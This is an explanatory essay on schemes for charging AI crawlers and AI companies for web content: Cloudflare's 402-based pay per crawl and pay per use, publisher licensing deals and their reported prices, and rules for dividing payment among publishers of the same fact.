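A mail server has nothing that a spammer would pay for except delivery, and spammers could always deliver through somebody else's computer. A crawler wants the page itself, so a website can hold it back until someone pays. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out a way to do this with a long-neglected part of the web's own protocol, the reply code 402, which means "Payment Required":

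1. The crawler's owner registers with Cloudflare and publishes a public key. The crawler signs every request with the matching secret key, much as a mail server signs messages with DKIM, so that nobody else can run up a bill in its name.
2. The site owner sets one price per request for the whole site and decides, for each crawler, whether to let it in free, charge it or block it.
3. The crawler asks for a page. If it has to pay, Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the price.
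4. The crawler leaves, or repeats the request with a line agreeing to the price. It can also state the most it will pay when it first asks, and it then pays only the site's price if that is lower.
5. Cloudflare sends the page with a line confirming the charge, and records the sale.
6. Cloudflare adds up the sales, bills the crawler's owner and pays the site.

A crawler without an account can't pay, so a request for money turns it away as surely as a block would.

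The sums are small for the buyer. If a site charged 0.2 cents per page, the same as it earns from a person's visit, Anthropic's 73,000 pages would have brought in $146. A company that copied a billion pages at this price would pay $2 million, which is little next to the cost of training a leading model. It costs about 0.27 cents for an AI assistant to read a page with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the charge would raise the cost of each page by about three quarters.

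Most crawlers can find a similar page elsewhere, however, so they have little reason to pay even a low price. According to inblog's *Pay Per Crawl*, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow adopted the system in February 2026 and found that many unauthorized crawlers stopped trying after a 402 reply. That is enough for a site that only wants to reduce the load on its servers, but the site earns nothing from a crawler that leaves. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* points out that the scheme also depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

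Pay per crawl was still in private testing in December 2025, when Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced custom prices and a list of participating sites that crawlers could look up. By July 2026 Cloudflare was moving away from charging per crawl. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it.

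Under the replacement, which Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) introduced as a test version on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's work and Cloudflare handles the billing. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, also notes that publishers get paid for the uses that buyers report. The price now follows the value of the page more closely, but the system relies on buyers to count their own uses. A company that reported only 900,000 of a million uses would cut its bill by a tenth, and the publisher couldn't check the figure against its own records, which show only how often a crawler fetched a page.

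Cloudflare is also testing a more general system, described in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026), that lets a site charge for any page or data set. Software pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually hold the value of a dollar. Amazon already offers something similar to its own hosting customers. Attention bonds for email lacked a cheap way to move a few cents between strangers, and these payments could provide one. InfoQ points out that they create a new problem for European sellers, who must work out sales tax from the buyer's location and can't do so if the buyer is anonymous.

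### What AI companies have paid

Large publishers mostly sell directly. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public relations publication, had more than 40 deals by late November 2026. Only about one in five has a reported price, and the two sides have rarely confirmed it. The reported figures come to roughly these amounts a year:

| Publisher | AI company | Reported payment a year |
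|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million |
| News Corp | OpenAI | $50 million or more |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million |
| *Times of India* publisher | OpenAI | About $5 million |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million |

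Together these deals are worth around $210 million a year, about three quarters of which goes to News Corp and Reddit. The payments are useful but small. Amazon's fee is a little under 1 percent of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion, but the paper would need at least 10 billion page views to earn as much from advertising at $2 per thousand views. The fee also allows Amazon to train its models on the articles, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

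An AI company may sign a licensing deal because it needs the text or because it fears a lawsuit. USA Today Co. is seeking $250 million from OpenAI. If OpenAI thought it had a 10 percent chance of losing that much, settling would be worth up to $25 million to it, not counting legal fees. News Corp, the *New York Times*, CNN and Reddit each license their work to at least one AI company while suing another, and News Corp's chief executive said that if companies wouldn't pay, "we'll sue you."

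The courts have not settled how strong the threat is. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, about $3,000 per book. Press Gazette reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, responded to CNN's lawsuit by saying "You can't copyright facts". If judges agree that AI answers take only facts, publishers will have much less to sell.

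A small publisher's threat to sue wouldn't worry OpenAI. An industry figure told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warns that such deals could squeeze out everyone else.

Groups of publishers have tried to bargain together. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body with about 2,200 members, made a deal with the AI company Bria, which agreed to give members who opted in half of its revenue from their work. In September 2025 Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard for adding machine-readable licence terms to robots.txt. Site owners can ask for a credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an answer uses their text. An associated collective is meant to negotiate for its members, as royalty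 societies do for songwriters. RSL lets bloggers set a price without hiring a lawyer, but crawlers can ignore both robots.txt and the price unless the site or its delivery network blocks them.

### Paying for each passage

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how much its AI products use their work. Digiday reports that the head of People Inc., a magazine publisher, called this "a la carte", in contrast to his company's "all you can eat" deal with OpenAI. Paying by use makes it unclear whom to pay when 22 publishers have reported the same fact.

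Mobius and colleagues, eight of whose fifteen members work at Microsoft, propose splitting every article into single facts and comments and keeping an index of who published each one and when. Suppose a local paper reports at nine in the morning that a bridge has closed, 21 other publishers repeat it, and an AI company pays one cent for using the fact in an answer. The researchers compare three ways to divide the cent:

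- **Equal shares.** Each of the 22 publishers gets about 0.045 cents.
- **First to publish.** The local paper gets the whole cent.
- **Hardest to replace.** Publishers earn more for material that the answer couldn't do without. Any of the 22 could supply the bridge closure, so it earns each of them little, and more of the money goes to comments that only one publisher has.

In the war coverage, established publishers with large newsrooms got 42 percent of the money under equal shares and 46 to 50 percent when the money went to whoever published first. Paying the first to publish also moved money from small publishers to a few large ones, so it may help local papers less than the bridge example suggests. The choice of rule made almost no difference when the researchers looked only at the articles a search had retrieved for each answer. In those small sets, 86 percent of the facts and comments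 seemed to come from a single publisher, because the sets left out the copies.

Equal shares would also invite a new kind of spam. Anyone could have GPT-6 Luna rewrite the bridge story for about 0.07 cents and collect 0.043 cents each time an answer used the fact, covering the cost after two answers. A hundred such sites would cut the local paper's share from 4.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Paying only the first publisher removes the reward for copying, but it depends on honest publication times. It could also reward someone who invents a fact, since nobody else will have published it first. The index records who made a claim, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't record whether the claim is true.

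### Who controls the gate

Paid email delivery and paid crawling both rely on a large company to turn away those who don't follow the rules, but the money moves differently:

| | Paid email delivery | Paid crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The sender | The company that copies or uses the page |
| Who gets the money | The delivery service | The publisher, through an intermediary |
| Who enforces the rules | Google, Microsoft and other mail providers | Cloudflare, Amazon and other networks that deliver web pages |
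| What a non-payer can do | Send its own mail and risk the spam folder | Find the same facts on another site |

This arrangement is better for writers than email's because the person who made the text gets paid. Any server can send a 402 reply, but small sites need an intermediary that already has the buyers, because no AI company will open an account with each of a million blogs. More than 20 percent of the web sits behind Cloudflare, according to Conroy, and Godberry Studios reports that the hosting company GoDaddy added Cloudflare's crawler controls to its service in April 2026. Cloudflare also sets the defaults, which matter a great deal because most owners of small sites never change them. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September its settings for new sites, and for free customers who hadn't chosen otherwise, would keep AI training crawlers and AI agents off pages with advertising.

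Google is in a stronger position than any other crawler's owner because its crawler gathers pages for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. The Next Web reports Cloudflare's complaint that this gives Google about twice as much access to data as its rivals. Britain is making Google let publishers opt out of its AI answers without losing their search ranking. Elsewhere, a publisher may be able to charge a small AI company while Google crawls its pages for free.

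Bandara and colleagues object to charging for every request. They argue that an AI agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, with limits on how fast it can read, and should pay only where the person would have to. This seems fair to someone whose assistant opens three pages to answer one question. But free pages earn money from advertisements, which an agent doesn't look at, so equal access would still leave the site without income. To make up for this, the researchers propose a subscription that counts the tokens an agent reads, which would again need somebody to count them.

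Charges can also shut out crawlers that serve the public, much as spam filters blocked Fenollosa's honest mail server. The studies that measured how much of the web is AI-generated relied on Common Crawl, which copies about two billion pages for each snapshot. At 0.2 cents a page, one snapshot would cost about $4 million.
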